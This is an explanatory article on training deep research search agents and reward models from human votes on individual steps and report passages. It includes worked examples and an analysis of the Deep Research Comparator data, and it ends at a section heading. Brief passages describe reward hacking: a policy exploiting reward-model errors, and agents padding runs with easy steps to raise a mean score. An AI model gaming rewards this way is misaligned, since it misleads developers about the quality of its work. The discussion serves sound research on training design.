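# Training reward models and search agents on human votes about individual steps and passages

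## Search agents, reward models and the case for judging parts of the work

Training on step and passage votes is a way to improve AI search agents with human feedback. A search agent is a language model that searches repeatedly, reads the results and then writes an answer or report. Readers can judge the whole work or vote on a single research step or passage. Developers can use these votes to train the model to produce more of what readers approved and less of what they rejected. This method combines two older practices, learning from human preferences between whole answers and marking individual steps in solutions to math problems.

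### What a search agent does

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes these systems with only three actions. The agent can send a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short excerpts; fetch the full content of a page; or stop and write. The system adds each result to a history, and the model receives that history and the original question before it produces its next action.

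A deep research agent is a search agent that writes long reports. Reconciling many sources that may disagree is a larger part of its job than finding one obscure fact. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit offer such systems. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for researchers, the designs are converging on one loop: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesize.

Many agents also write out a short thought before each action. A trajectory is the full record of one run: the question, each thought, action and search result in order, and the final report. The runs in the dataset *DeepResearch-9K* (2026) look much like this, with reasoning, a call to a search tool, more reasoning, and at the end an answer that others can check. A step is one unit of a trajectory as an annotator sees it, usually a thought with its action. A passage is a stretch of the report that the annotator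 highlights; research papers usually call it a span.

Search agents' trajectories are long. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models released in the first half of 2026 on 413 questions written by practising US attorneys. The mean number of tool calls per question ranged from 21.5 to 112.3, depending on the model, so a run of forty steps is ordinary. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 28.7 calls and got 42.9% of the questions fully right, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 112.3 calls and got 15.5% fully right. The length of a trajectory is therefore a poor guide to its quality, and finding out which steps were worth taking requires looking at the steps themselves.

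### An invented example

In an invented example that later sections return to, someone asks a deep research agent whether a certain drug shortened hospital stays. The agent takes six steps, and one reader votes on some of them.

| Part of the trajectory | What it contains | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Plans the research: find the main trial, then check its results | Upvote |
| Step 2 | Searches for the drug's name and "length of stay" | None |
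| Step 3 | Relies on the manufacturer's press release | Downvote |
| Step 4 | Opens the published trial report | Upvote |
| Step 5 | Misreads a figure: takes a 2.1-day reduction in one subgroup for the result in all patients, which was 0.4 days | None |
| Step 6 | Writes a report of four passages | See below |
| Passage 1 | Answers that the drug shortened stays by 2.1 days | None |
| Passage 2 | Describes the design of the trial, with a link to it | Upvote |
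| Passage 3 | Repeats the press release's claim that patients "recover faster" | Downvote |
| Passage 4 | Lists side effects, correctly | None |

Step 3 is an example of what Yu and colleagues call sourcing bias, in which an agent relies on a source because it came early or stood out. The reader caught this mistake but missed the one at step 5, which makes the report's main answer wrong. Step 5 was therefore left blank, just like the good search at step 2.

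### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A policy is a rule for assigning probabilities to next outputs, so the agent model is a policy. Fine-tuning is further training that changes those probabilities by adjusting the model's internal numbers.

The simplest kind is imitation, in which developers collect trajectories they consider good and train the model to make each next piece of text in them more probable. Writing such trajectories by hand is prohibitively expensive for tasks like writing a research report, according to *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of agent training by Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025). So developers usually let a model generate them and keep the best. For *Sage-A1.5* (2026), a general-purpose agent, a second language model checked whether each report met criteria written for its question and whether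 the search evidence supported its claims. Only trajectories above a set score entered the training data. This kind of filter accepts or rejects whole trajectories, so if the drug trajectory passed, the model would learn to rely on press releases as well as to open trial reports.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own runs, or trajectories, and each receives a numerical reward. Training makes the outputs in high-reward runs more likely and those in low-reward runs less likely. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, E[R(τ)], where τ is a trajectory the policy generates and R(τ) is its reward. Reinforcement learning lets the policy find methods that no example contained and learn from failures as well as successes.

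When a question has a known answer, the reward can be simple. *Seer* (2026), a system for small deep research agents, scores a run 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong or missing. A report on whether a drug works well enough to recommend has no answer key. Sang and colleagues name the lack of an answer key as one of the main open difficulties for deep research agents, because people judge reports by qualities such as insight and critical analysis. The usual workaround is to train a second model to predict how people would judge a report.

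### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

That second model is a reward model, which is trained to predict human judgements. Its score is then used to select outputs or to train the model that produces them. A reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, r.

People find it hard to put a consistent number on a report, so developers more often show them two and ask which is better. In this account such a choice is a report vote. To turn many choices into scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents as the standard starting point for language models:

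P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two reports, and P is the predicted probability that a reader picks A. P is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A scores one point higher, and about 88% when A scores two points higher. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

The reward model starts with more or less arbitrary scores. For each vote, the training procedure computes the probability that the formula gave to the reader's actual choice, then adjusts the model to raise that probability (formally, it minimizes the negative logarithm of P). The lower the probability was, the more the vote changes the model. After enough votes, the model can score reports that no person has read.

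The formula assumes that a single number can represent everything a reader cares about. If one reader wants brevity and another wants detail, it can only average their preferences.

### The credit assignment problem

The reader might also compare the drug report with a second one, whose agent never found the trial, and sensibly prefer the first. Training on that preference would reward all six steps equally, including the steps involving the press release and the misread figure.

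Credit assignment means working out which steps of a trajectory deserve credit or blame for the result. This is hard with forty steps, because a choice between two reports carries at most one bit of information, while labeling each step good or bad would take forty. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. It gives the example of one wrong tool call at turn 3, after which dozens of correct actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

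In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the policy attempts the same question several times. GRPO then takes each run's reward, subtracts the group's mean, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two runs out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful run gets about +1.7 and each failed run about -0.6. *My FAULT* (2026), a paper on credit assignment for agents, describes how every step in a run receives that run's value. If all eight runs fail, every value is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group's outcomes, even if some of the steps were good.

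Outcome signals are still useful. Over thousands of runs, a habit such as trusting press releases should turn up more often in failures than in successes, and averaging will slowly penalize it. Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories. But averaging needs a great many runs and, when the reward comes from people, a great many votes.

Yu and colleagues point out that a correct response may not come from valid reasoning. An agent that guesses well from search excerpts, without opening the pages, gets full marks each time it guesses right, and averaging cannot remove this error.

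### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward is a score for the final result only, while a process reward is a score for an intermediate step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form of a process reward as a function of the question and all steps so far, with an output between 0 and 1. The earlier steps matter because opening the trial report is a good fourth step but would be wasted as the ninth if the agent had already read it.

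A vote on a report is an outcome signal, a vote on a step is a process signal, and a vote on a passage is somewhere between the two. Passage votes apply to the finished report, but they show which part of it was good, and a passage can often be traced to the step that supplied it, as passage 3 can to the press release in step 3.

A step vote records a reader's opinion of a step, though, and does not directly measure its credit. To define credit, Zhang compares two continuations from the exact point before the step, one with the actual step and one with a stated alternative, and treats everything afterwards in the same way. The step's credit is the average difference in final reward. By that definition, step 3 might have positive credit if the press release named the trial and so made step 4 possible, even though the reader downvoted it because relying on a press release is bad research in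 their opinion. A developer who wants more correct answers needs to know a step's credit, but one who wants research that readers can trust also has reason to care about their opinions. Zhang treats judges and learned step scores as proxies for credit until somebody checks them against such a comparison.

Drozdov and colleagues, by contrast, grade only what the agent submits. They argue that comparing a run with a reference path is a poor test, because different paths can reach the same answer and similar paths can end differently. That is a strong reason not to require one correct order of steps, but a weaker objection to votes, since a reader can approve of step 4 without believing that every good run must include it. In their own results, the models received between 68% and 86% of the available credit on average, but none got even half of the answers entirely right. A reward of 0 for every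 flawed answer would therefore ignore most of the partly good work.

### Votes, trained labels and behaviour

Developers get human judgements of an agent's work in several forms, and results from one form do not necessarily hold for another. An explicit vote is a deliberate click by a reader, who may be an ordinary user with no instructions. A trained label comes from an annotator who follows written rules. The best-known step labels are trained labels from PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical solutions in which paid labellers checked each step for correctness. Zheng and colleagues describe such data as high-fidelity but costly and limited in scale, which is why many projects now generate step labels automatically.

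Signals inferred from behaviour require no judgement from the user. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of feedback to conversational agents, lists clicks, skips and time spent on a page as examples. These signals are attractive because they are plentiful. In 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found only 65 explicit dislikes, but 10,337 cases in which a user repeated a query. It also counted 756 cases of skimming, inferred when the next message came too soon for the user to have read the answer.

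Behavioural signals are harder to interpret than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Hong and colleagues note that a user who shares an answer may be pleased with it or complaining about it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on the feedback implicit in users' follow-up messages. Using the content of that feedback helped on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more complex ones, which are closer to what people ask a deep research agent. Both studies concern chat, where users react to a single answer. In a trajectory of forty steps, a behavioural signal also rarely shows which step the user is reacting to.

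### From votes to a better agent

Votes on steps and passages can improve an agent in two ways. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), which describes a platform for collecting such votes, lists both as possible uses for the data.

One way to use the votes is to train a reward model on them. The model then scores new outputs, either to pick the best of several candidates or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A few thousand votes can thus guide training on far more runs than anyone could read. But the reward model's mistakes affect just as many runs, and a policy in training tends to learn to exploit them. It then raises its score without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. *My FAULT* warns that learned step rewards encourage this.

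The other route is direct fine-tuning, which leaves out the separate reward model. The votes determine which recorded outputs become more likely and which less, measured against a frozen copy of the policy from before training, called the reference model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this with pairs of outputs in which one is marked as better, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does it with single upvotes and downvotes. In the drug example, direct fine-tuning would make the agent more likely to open the trial report at step 4 and less likely to rely on the press release at step 3. A reward model would first have to learn from those two votes, and many others, what separates a good source from a bad one. It could then score sources for a question about a different drug that no reader had voted on.

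## How votes on steps and passages are collected

Both routes need votes on particular steps or passages, but most projects on deep research agents still ask people to compare whole reports. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts chose the better of two reports by criteria such as usefulness and completeness. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark with 360 reports from nine systems, adds preferences on separate dimensions of quality, but these also apply to whole reports. The main exception is *Deep Research Comparator*, which a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon published in July 2025.

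### Two agents side by side

The platform is a website where an annotator types in a question and two agents research it. Their work appears side by side, without naming the agents. Each step appears while the agents are still working, with an upvote and a downvote button. Once both reports are complete, the annotator chooses the better one, and can also highlight any text in either report and vote on it. During the experiment, the annotator had to choose one of the reports. The released version also has buttons for "Tie" and "Both are bad".

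The team tested three agents. Perplexity Deep Research is a commercial product. GPT Researcher is an open-source system in which several agents work in parallel, which the team ran with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The team built the third, Simple DeepResearch, as a baseline using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. At each turn it writes a thought and then takes one of five actions: plan, search, draft the report, summarize the work so far, or submit the final report. A summary replaces everything before it, so that models with short context windows can continue working.

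Seventeen university students and industry researchers cast the votes. In one published example, the question was how personal details in journalists' biographies affect public trust in them. The annotator preferred Perplexity's report and upvoted two of its sentences, one of which stated that, according to research, such details hardly affect a journalist's credibility. The annotator also upvoted Simple DeepResearch's first step, which contained a long thought about how to structure the article, followed by a plan in several parts. These votes do not show whether the annotator had checked the claim about research, or which part of the plan was good.

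### What the experiment collected

The experiment covered 176 queries and, according to the paper's text, produced 1,281 votes on steps and 593 on passages. The paper's table of upvotes and downvotes appears to have its column headings swapped. Under "Text Span", it lists 445 upvotes and 151 downvotes for GPT Researcher. That is an upvote rate of 74.66%, which matches the rate the team published for the agent's steps. The other two agents' rates also match only if those columns hold the step votes. The totals would then be 1,284 votes on steps and 594 on passages, within three votes of the figures in the text. The table below switches the headings and adds upvote rates for passages, which the team did not publish.

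| Agent | Score from report votes | Step votes, up / down | Step upvote rate | Passage votes, up / down | Passage upvote rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | 1135 | 445 / 151 | 74.7% | 255 / 33 | 88.5% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 1087 | 352 / 36 | 90.7% | 161 / 17 | 90.4% |
| Simple DeepResearch | 1000 | 271 / 29 | 90.3% | 101 / 27 | 78.9% |
| All | | 1,068 / 216 | 83.2% | 517 / 77 | 87.0% |

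The scores in the second column come from the Bradley-Terry formula, with the baseline fixed at 1000.

The dataset is small, with about 7.3 step votes and 3.4 passage votes per query. If each query produced one pair of reports, there were about 3.6 step votes per trajectory and 1.7 passage votes per report. Downvotes are much rarer, with about six for every ten trajectories and one for every four or five reports. A reward model that predicted an upvote for every step would be 83% accurate.

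*Deep Research Comparator* suggests training agents on votes on steps and passages, but the team did not train any models. The project's public repository contains the code for the website and the agents, but its instructions don't mention the votes. The votes don't appear to be public, and no published model appears to have been trained on them.

### The best reports and the worst-rated steps

GPT Researcher came first on reports and last on steps, by a wide margin. The team thinks this is mainly because of how it displays its work. Its agents run in parallel, so their messages arrive in a loose order, and they are often abstract or minimal, while Simple DeepResearch shows a full thought with each action. Annotators who see only a few words about a search can hardly judge whether it was good.

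The other votes fit this explanation. Readers upvoted 88.5% of the passages they judged in GPT Researcher's reports, so they didn't dislike its work in general. A language model that graded the agents on a separate benchmark also ranked GPT Researcher first. Simple DeepResearch ranked last on both reports and passages, though it received only 128 passage votes. But GPT Researcher may have taken worse steps and made up for them by searching more widely. To separate the two explanations, the team would have had to show annotators the same runs with fuller and with terser descriptions.

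Pooling step votes from different agents is risky. A reward model trained on all 1,284 votes could learn that long, orderly descriptions are good and short ones are bad, and then score an agent higher for describing the same search at greater length. Comparing only steps from the same agent would remove much of this problem. Poor displays of agents' steps are also common. *InterDeepResearch* (2026), a study of how people work with deep research systems, reports that most commercial products show some of the research process, but typically in simplified and incomplete form.

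### How far the annotators agreed

To measure agreement, the team gave annotators four fixed questions and recorded how their preferences split between the two agents in each pair. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of annotators who preferred the first agent in the column heading.

| Question | GPT Researcher vs Perplexity | GPT Researcher vs Simple DeepResearch | Perplexity vs Simple DeepResearch |
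|---|---|---|---|
| Golf properties in Spain | 100 / 0 | 60 / 40 | 50 / 50 |
| Journalists' biographies | 100 / 0 | 50 / 50 | 80 / 20 |
| Makers of remote car starters | 80 / 20 | 50 / 50 | 67 / 33 |
| Anime fans and their devices | 75 / 25 | 50 / 50 | 80 / 20 |

Four of the twelve comparisons split evenly and only two were unanimous. The team describes agreement as relatively low and suggests this is due to the small number of queries and the similar quality of the agents. The percentages are also consistent with five or fewer voters per comparison. If so, one changed vote could shift a result substantially.

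GPT Researcher clearly beat Perplexity, and Perplexity mostly beat Simple DeepResearch, so under the Bradley-Terry formula GPT Researcher should have beaten Simple DeepResearch by the widest margin. Instead, they nearly tied. With so few voters, this may be chance, but it could also happen if readers valued different things in different pairs, which a single score cannot represent.

The team measured agreement only on votes about reports, not on votes about steps or passages, which would be new as training data. Measuring agreement on passages would have been difficult because annotators choose their own highlights, and two people will rarely mark the same words.

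### What counts as a step

In *Deep Research Comparator*, each agent's designer decides what a step contains. Even a single thought with its action can be too large for one vote. In the drug example, the reader downvoted step 3 for relying on a press release. If that step included the search that found the press release, the downvote also applies to the search, which did no harm.

A step can be divided into parts that annotators judge separately. In *ToolComp* (2025), a set of problems that require several tools, trained annotators mark the thought, the choice of action and the action's input separately, so they can accept the decision to search but reject the query.

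Dividing further eventually leaves pieces too small to judge. *StepWiser* (2025), which concerns step-by-step reasoning without human votes, compares two ways of dividing a model's text. One cuts at every blank line, and the other has a language model split the text into chunks that each serve one clear purpose, such as simplifying one term of an equation. The second way gives more coherent units, and a reader can more easily approve or reject a chunk that has its own purpose.

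When an agent delegates work to other agents, its steps can contain smaller steps. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents annotation software for such cases. The software reads six formats that developers use to record agent runs and turns each run into an ordered, nested list. It leaves a step unselected if that step contains smaller ones, so that nobody labels the same work twice.

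One run shows why readers need to judge the workers' rounds as well as the coordinator's steps. A coordinating agent passed questions to two workers. It asked one worker twice for notable American character actors, and received Charlie Chaplin after four rounds of searching and Marlon Brando after four more, neither of which helped. It then asked the other worker who owned KWPW, which produced the right name, Bill McCutcheon, and had that worker check whether he was an actor. In its last round, the worker reasoned that he was a software engineer, then answered yes. The final answer was correct, so a reader judging only the result would approve of the whole run. A reader judging the coordinator's steps would also find the decision to check sensible. Only someone who opened the worker's last round would see the contradiction.

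Splitting a run into finer steps exposes more errors but gives readers more to judge. A developer who expects three or four votes per run may do better to show ten meaningful steps than a hundred small ones, and make the details available on request.

### What an upvote means

An upvote button leaves users to decide what makes a step good. Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) asked users a more precise question in *BrowserArena*, a study of agents that click through websites. These agents write down an immediate goal before each action. Users marked whether the step was correct given that goal and, if not, explained why.

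The team grouped the explanations to find recurring failures, such as agents getting stuck on pop-up banners, and then built larger tests for each. It used the labels for diagnosis, not training. Training on them would leave a gap, because the labels judge each step against a goal the agent sets for itself. If the drug agent's stated goal at step 3 was to find out what the manufacturer claimed, relying on the press release fully met that goal.

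Designers must also decide whether to add a neutral option. With only two buttons, a reader who finds a step acceptable but unimportant will probably leave it blank, which makes it look the same as a step the reader never saw. A neutral button helps only if all readers understand it the same way. In *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025), a language model labelled steps in reasoning about images, and "neutral" meant relevant but with minor flaws or gaps. A reader of search trajectories might instead use it for a flawless search that found nothing new.

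People also differ in how readily they choose the middle option. Anupam and colleagues had new annotators compare pairs of runs on 25 of their tasks, with "tie" as an option. Annotators agreed with each other 57.6% of the time, and 83% once ties were removed. The team concludes that people mostly ranked the agents in the same order but had different thresholds for calling one better. That is plausible, though removing ties also removes many of the hardest cases, which would raise agreement anyway.

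The result suggests another explanation for the even splits in *Deep Research Comparator*, whose annotators had no tie button during the experiment. Some may have seen no real difference between two reports and picked one more or less at random, which a training program would then treat as a firm preference.

### Free voting and compulsory labelling

The public rarely votes when voting is optional. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website where a language model reviews research papers in individual comments. Anonymous users saw 27,587 comments and voted on 690, or 2.5%, which is about one vote for every two reviews. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025), a public tool that answers questions from the scientific literature, answered 30,200 questions in nine weeks and received 2,433 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

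People who have agreed to take part in a study vote far more. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of another AI system that reviews papers, participants could also choose whether to vote on a comment, and they cast 725 votes in 38 sessions, or about 19 per session. The gap is very large, though recruitment may not explain all of it because the two reviewing systems differ in other ways. The annotators of *Deep Research Comparator* were also recruited, so a public version of the website would probably get fewer votes per query.

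The advantage of optional votes is that people who bother to vote usually have an opinion. But the votes are a biased sample, because readers vote on what they notice. They may notice the press release at step 3, but they won't notice a misread figure like the one at step 5 unless they open the source.

Requiring annotators to label every step leaves no step without a vote and means they must at least look at each one. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently labelled every step of each trajectory, with a neutral option, and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Labelling every step takes a lot of skilled time, and some labels come from people who had no strong view.

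*ToolComp* also has annotators correct each step they mark as incorrect, and the model continues from the corrected version. The faulty step and its correction share the same context, so they directly form a preference pair for DPO. However, the correction also changes the rest of the run. If an annotator corrected the misread figure at step 5, the drug agent would write that stays fell by 0.4 days, and the report would not contain the false passage 1. The trajectory would then not show what the agent does after a mistake or whether it can recover without help.

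### Asking before the research instead of after

People can also judge steps before the agent takes them. In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) recruited computer science researchers to use a deep research system for five weeks. For each query, the system proposed eight actions, such as "Add a section on datasets". Users ticked the ones they wanted, received a report that followed their choices, and judged whether the agent had carried out each chosen action well. They also gave a reason for every decision.

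Nineteen people in the study made 8,103 selections and 5,230 judgements of execution. They worked about 450 hours in total at $30 to $45 an hour, so each selection or judgement cost roughly $1 to $1.50. Unlike the votes from *Deep Research Comparator*, this dataset is public.

Users most often rejected an action because it narrowed the question too much. They also objected to irrelevant topics and to actions that missed what they wanted from the query, but blamed the system's limitations in only 19 cases. These differences would not have been visible from downvotes alone. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) also collect reasons in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, where annotators mark the passages they like or dislike in a model's response and explain why.

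Still, opinions about proposals differ from votes on steps. By design, half of the proposals concern the content or style of the report, and the rest concern the scope of the question or ideas for the user's own research. Users judged them from short descriptions, before the system had done the research for the report. Such data could teach an agent which sections a reader wants, but it would be of little use for teaching the agent to open the trial report instead of stopping at the press release.

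### Labels that a model proposes

A language model can speed up labelling by drafting the questions that annotators answer. In the software by Huang and colleagues, the annotator describes the purpose of the labels in one line, and a model reads ten randomly chosen runs and proposes up to three questions with up to four possible answers each. When the purpose was to find which step caused a wrong answer, one model proposed asking whether each step was correct, with the options yes, no and irrelevant. The annotator can edit the proposed questions and answers. A question can also depend on an earlier answer. For example, a question about what went wrong can appear only after the annotator has marked an error as critical.

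The model then answers the same questions as the annotator. The software records whether a person or a model gave each answer and never lets a model's answer overwrite a person's. Annotating a run takes the model three to five seconds and costs a fraction of a cent per call.

There is little evidence that such labels are reliable. Huang and colleagues had two models label the same six runs, and the models agreed on 20 of 22 answers (91%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.82. But with so few answers, the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from about 72% to 97%. Both labellers were also models, which may make the same mistakes, so the test doesn't show how well either would agree with a person.

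Two other studies did compare models with people, and got very different results. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person and the model GPT-OSS-120B marked kinds of behaviour in the same 56 steps. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.43 for retrieval, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, which the model found in 18 steps and the person in 8. For *ClawTrack* (2026), three experienced professionals and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 turns of agents' work, and kappa between the model and the average human score was 0.85. The professionals agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.87.

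The difference is most likely because everyone in ClawTrack's test followed the same scoring guide, written for that task, though the models and questions also differed. A developer who wants to use labels proposed by a model would therefore benefit from first writing specific criteria and testing them on a sample that people have labelled without seeing the model's answers. Annotators who see a suggestion first may accept it, which would make agreement look better than it is.

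### What a training record must contain

A vote is useful for training only if developers can reconstruct what it was about. The table lists what they need to store with each vote.

| What to store | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact text the model received before the step, and the exact text it produced | Fine-tuning changes the probability of an output in a given context, so a paraphrase of either is not enough |
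| The agent's version, including its model, instructions and tools | Votes on an old version may concern mistakes that the new one no longer makes |
| The search results and pages the agent saw | Web pages change, and a choice of source can only be judged against the alternatives |
| Every step and passage on display, with or without a vote | Otherwise a step that a reader skipped looks the same as one that never appeared |
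| An identifier for the annotator | Developers need it to find careless voters and to allow for differences in taste |

The context needs care because the annotator and the agent may not see the same text. When Simple DeepResearch summarizes its work, the summary replaces the earlier steps in the model's context, but the annotator can still read them. If the agent then repeats a search, the annotator may downvote it as careless, even though the model had no record of the first search. Training on that downvote without the exact context would teach the model the wrong lesson, because the mistake was leaving the first search out of the summary.

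*Deep Research Comparator* requires every agent to use an output format with fields for the steps, the report and the citations. The format does not require the model's full input, the agent's version or the search results. The developers can log these separately for agents they run themselves, but generally not for a commercial product like Perplexity's. Votes on such a product's steps could therefore help train a reward model that reads displayed text, but could not be used to fine-tune the product's own model.

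Items without votes show how much a reader passed over. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* can report a voting rate of 2.5% only because the website counted every comment it displayed. *Deep Research Comparator* publishes the number of votes but not the number of steps displayed, so its readers cannot calculate what share of the steps annotators judged. A log of which items each annotator scrolled to or opened would be better still, though a missing vote on an opened step would remain ambiguous.

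The annotator's identity is the easiest item to lose. Balepur and colleagues removed one of their twenty recruits for repeatedly giving the same reasons, a pattern they could detect only because they knew who had written each one. They also had GPT-5 predict which actions a user would select. Its predictions improved considerably when it was given that user's earlier selections, more than when it was given the same number of examples from a mixture of users.

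*Deep Research Comparator* requires no login, and all submissions are anonymous. This makes it easy to take part, but ten sessions by one careless person may look like ten different people who agree. A random code stored in the person's browser would link most of these sessions without revealing a name, as long as the person kept using the same browser and did not clear its data.

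## Training a reward model on step and passage votes

Step votes can serve as training labels for a reward model. After training on many votes, the model takes the question, everything the agent had done so far and the step itself, and predicts the probability p that a reader would upvote the step. Passage votes work in much the same way, except that the developer first has to cut the report into pieces and decide which of them a highlight covers.

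### From a vote to a loss

The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual vote using a formula called binary cross-entropy. The loss is −ln(p) for an upvote and −ln(1 − p) for a downvote. It is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and grows without limit as the model becomes confident and wrong. Suppose a half-trained model makes these predictions for the three steps of the drug trajectory that have votes:

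| Step | Vote | p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans the research | Upvote | 0.9 | −ln(0.9) = 0.105 |
| 3. Relies on the press release | Downvote | 0.6 | −ln(0.4) = 0.916 |
| 4. Opens the trial report | Upvote | 0.8 | −ln(0.8) = 0.223 |

The mean loss is 0.415, and almost three quarters of the total comes from step 3. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the raw score s, from which the model computes p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The slope of the loss with respect to s is p − 1 for an upvote and p for a downvote, which gives −0.1, 0.6 and −0.2 for these steps. Training therefore pushes the score of step 3 down three times as hard as it pushes the score of step 4 up.

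Steps 2, 5 and 6 have no votes, so they don't count towards the loss, but they stay in the model's input as part of the history of later steps. Treating blanks as downvotes would teach the model that the sensible search at step 2 was bad, and treating them as upvotes would teach it that the misread figure at step 5 was good.

A reward model can score every step of a solution in a single pass. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had the model predict a label after the last word of each step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, inserted a special marker after each step and passed the model's internal state at that point to a small extra network, which returned the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect".

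In both designs, the prediction for step 3 depends only on the text up to step 3. A reader who votes after finishing the report has also seen the later steps, and may downvote a search because it led nowhere, even if it looked sensible at the time. Storing the time of each vote would let a developer check whether late votes differ from early ones.

A reward model can also write an explanation before giving a label. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, trained one for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Its loss has one term for the explanation and one for the label. A thumbs-down alone supplies only the label, which is another reason to ask voters why they voted that way.

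When step votes are few, it matters what the reward model is trained on first. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. They first trained a reward model to predict whether final answers were right, which required no annotators, and then trained it on the step labels. A developer with many report votes and few step votes could likewise start with the report votes.

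A low loss can also be misleading because upvotes are so common. On the 1,284 step votes from *Deep Research Comparator*, a model that predicted 0.83 for every step would have a mean loss of about 0.45. A useful reward model needs a clearly lower loss than that on votes held back from training. Giving downvotes more weight increases their influence on the model, but p then underestimates the chance of an upvote.

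### From step scores to a trajectory score

Choosing between whole runs takes one number per run. Developers can multiply the step scores, take the lowest or take the mean, and these rules can disagree completely. Here are three invented runs:

| Run | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps, each scored 0.8 | **0.51** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 steps, each scored 0.9 | 0.12 | **0.90** | 0.90 |
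| 19 steps scored 0.95 and one scored 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | **0.91** |

Lightman and colleagues use the product of the step scores, which they define as the probability that every step is correct. This standard suits a mathematical proof much better than research, where a wasted search does little harm. The product also penalizes long runs. If a model gave every step a score of 0.97, a run of 22 steps would get 0.51 and a run of 112 steps would get 0.03. In the legal research tests by Drozdov and colleagues, the mean number of tool calls ranged from about 22 to about 112, so the product would mostly have measured length.

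*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the lowest step score as the score of the whole chain. It does this for chains of logical deductions, where one invalid step breaks the argument. In the drug trajectory, though, the press release would hold the score of the whole run at 0.6 even if the agent later corrected everything it had taken from the release. Using the minimum also penalizes length somewhat, because a longer run gives the reward model more chances to score a good step very low by mistake.

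A single bad step may lower the mean only slightly, even if it makes the answer wrong. An agent can also reduce a mistake's effect on the mean by adding easy, popular steps, such as restating its plan. Summing the scores is worse, since every extra step with a positive score raises the total.

In mathematics, it made little difference whether a solution's score was the product or the minimum of its step scores. Lightman and colleagues had a reward model pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. It picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems. When neutral steps were counted as negative, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. The researchers did not test the mean, and their solutions probably varied much less in length than search agents' runs do.

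### What a step label should mean

A reader may upvote a step because it is correct, useful or well explained. In the drug trajectory, a step can have one of these qualities and lack another. The search at step 2 is useful but makes no claim that could be correct or incorrect. Step 3 may report the press release accurately but is a poor basis for an answer. At step 5, the agent might explain clearly how it read the results table and still have the wrong figure.

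Under the instructions for PRM800K, the dataset of Lightman and colleagues, a step is neutral if it is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and positive if it also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers subjects beyond mathematics, counts a step as good even if it heads in the wrong direction, as long as it is a logical thing to try. Correct but redundant steps are only "OK".

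Both schemes also mark down correct steps that are hard to check, and *VersaPRM* gives obscure references as an example. That is reasonable for a textbook exercise but would be counterproductive for a search agent, which often has to find obscure references. Kim and colleagues' labels suit search better because they depend on whether the reasoning is valid and whether the documents the agent retrieved support it.

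Gadetsky and colleagues point out another ambiguity in step scores. Some reward models estimate whether a step is correct, while others estimate the chance that the run will reach a correct answer. A correct step in a run that is very unlikely to succeed would score high on the first measure and low on the second. A model can learn from votes only what readers can judge, and few readers can estimate a run's chance of success from its third step. Labels for the chance of success usually come from automatic methods that continue the run many times and count the successes.

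Asking voters "Was this a sensible thing to do, given what the agent knew?" would remove some of the confusion, because the question is about usefulness and discourages hindsight. Voters would still miss the misread figure unless they also opened the source, so a developer who cares about accuracy needs to ask about it separately.

### Step labels began in mathematics

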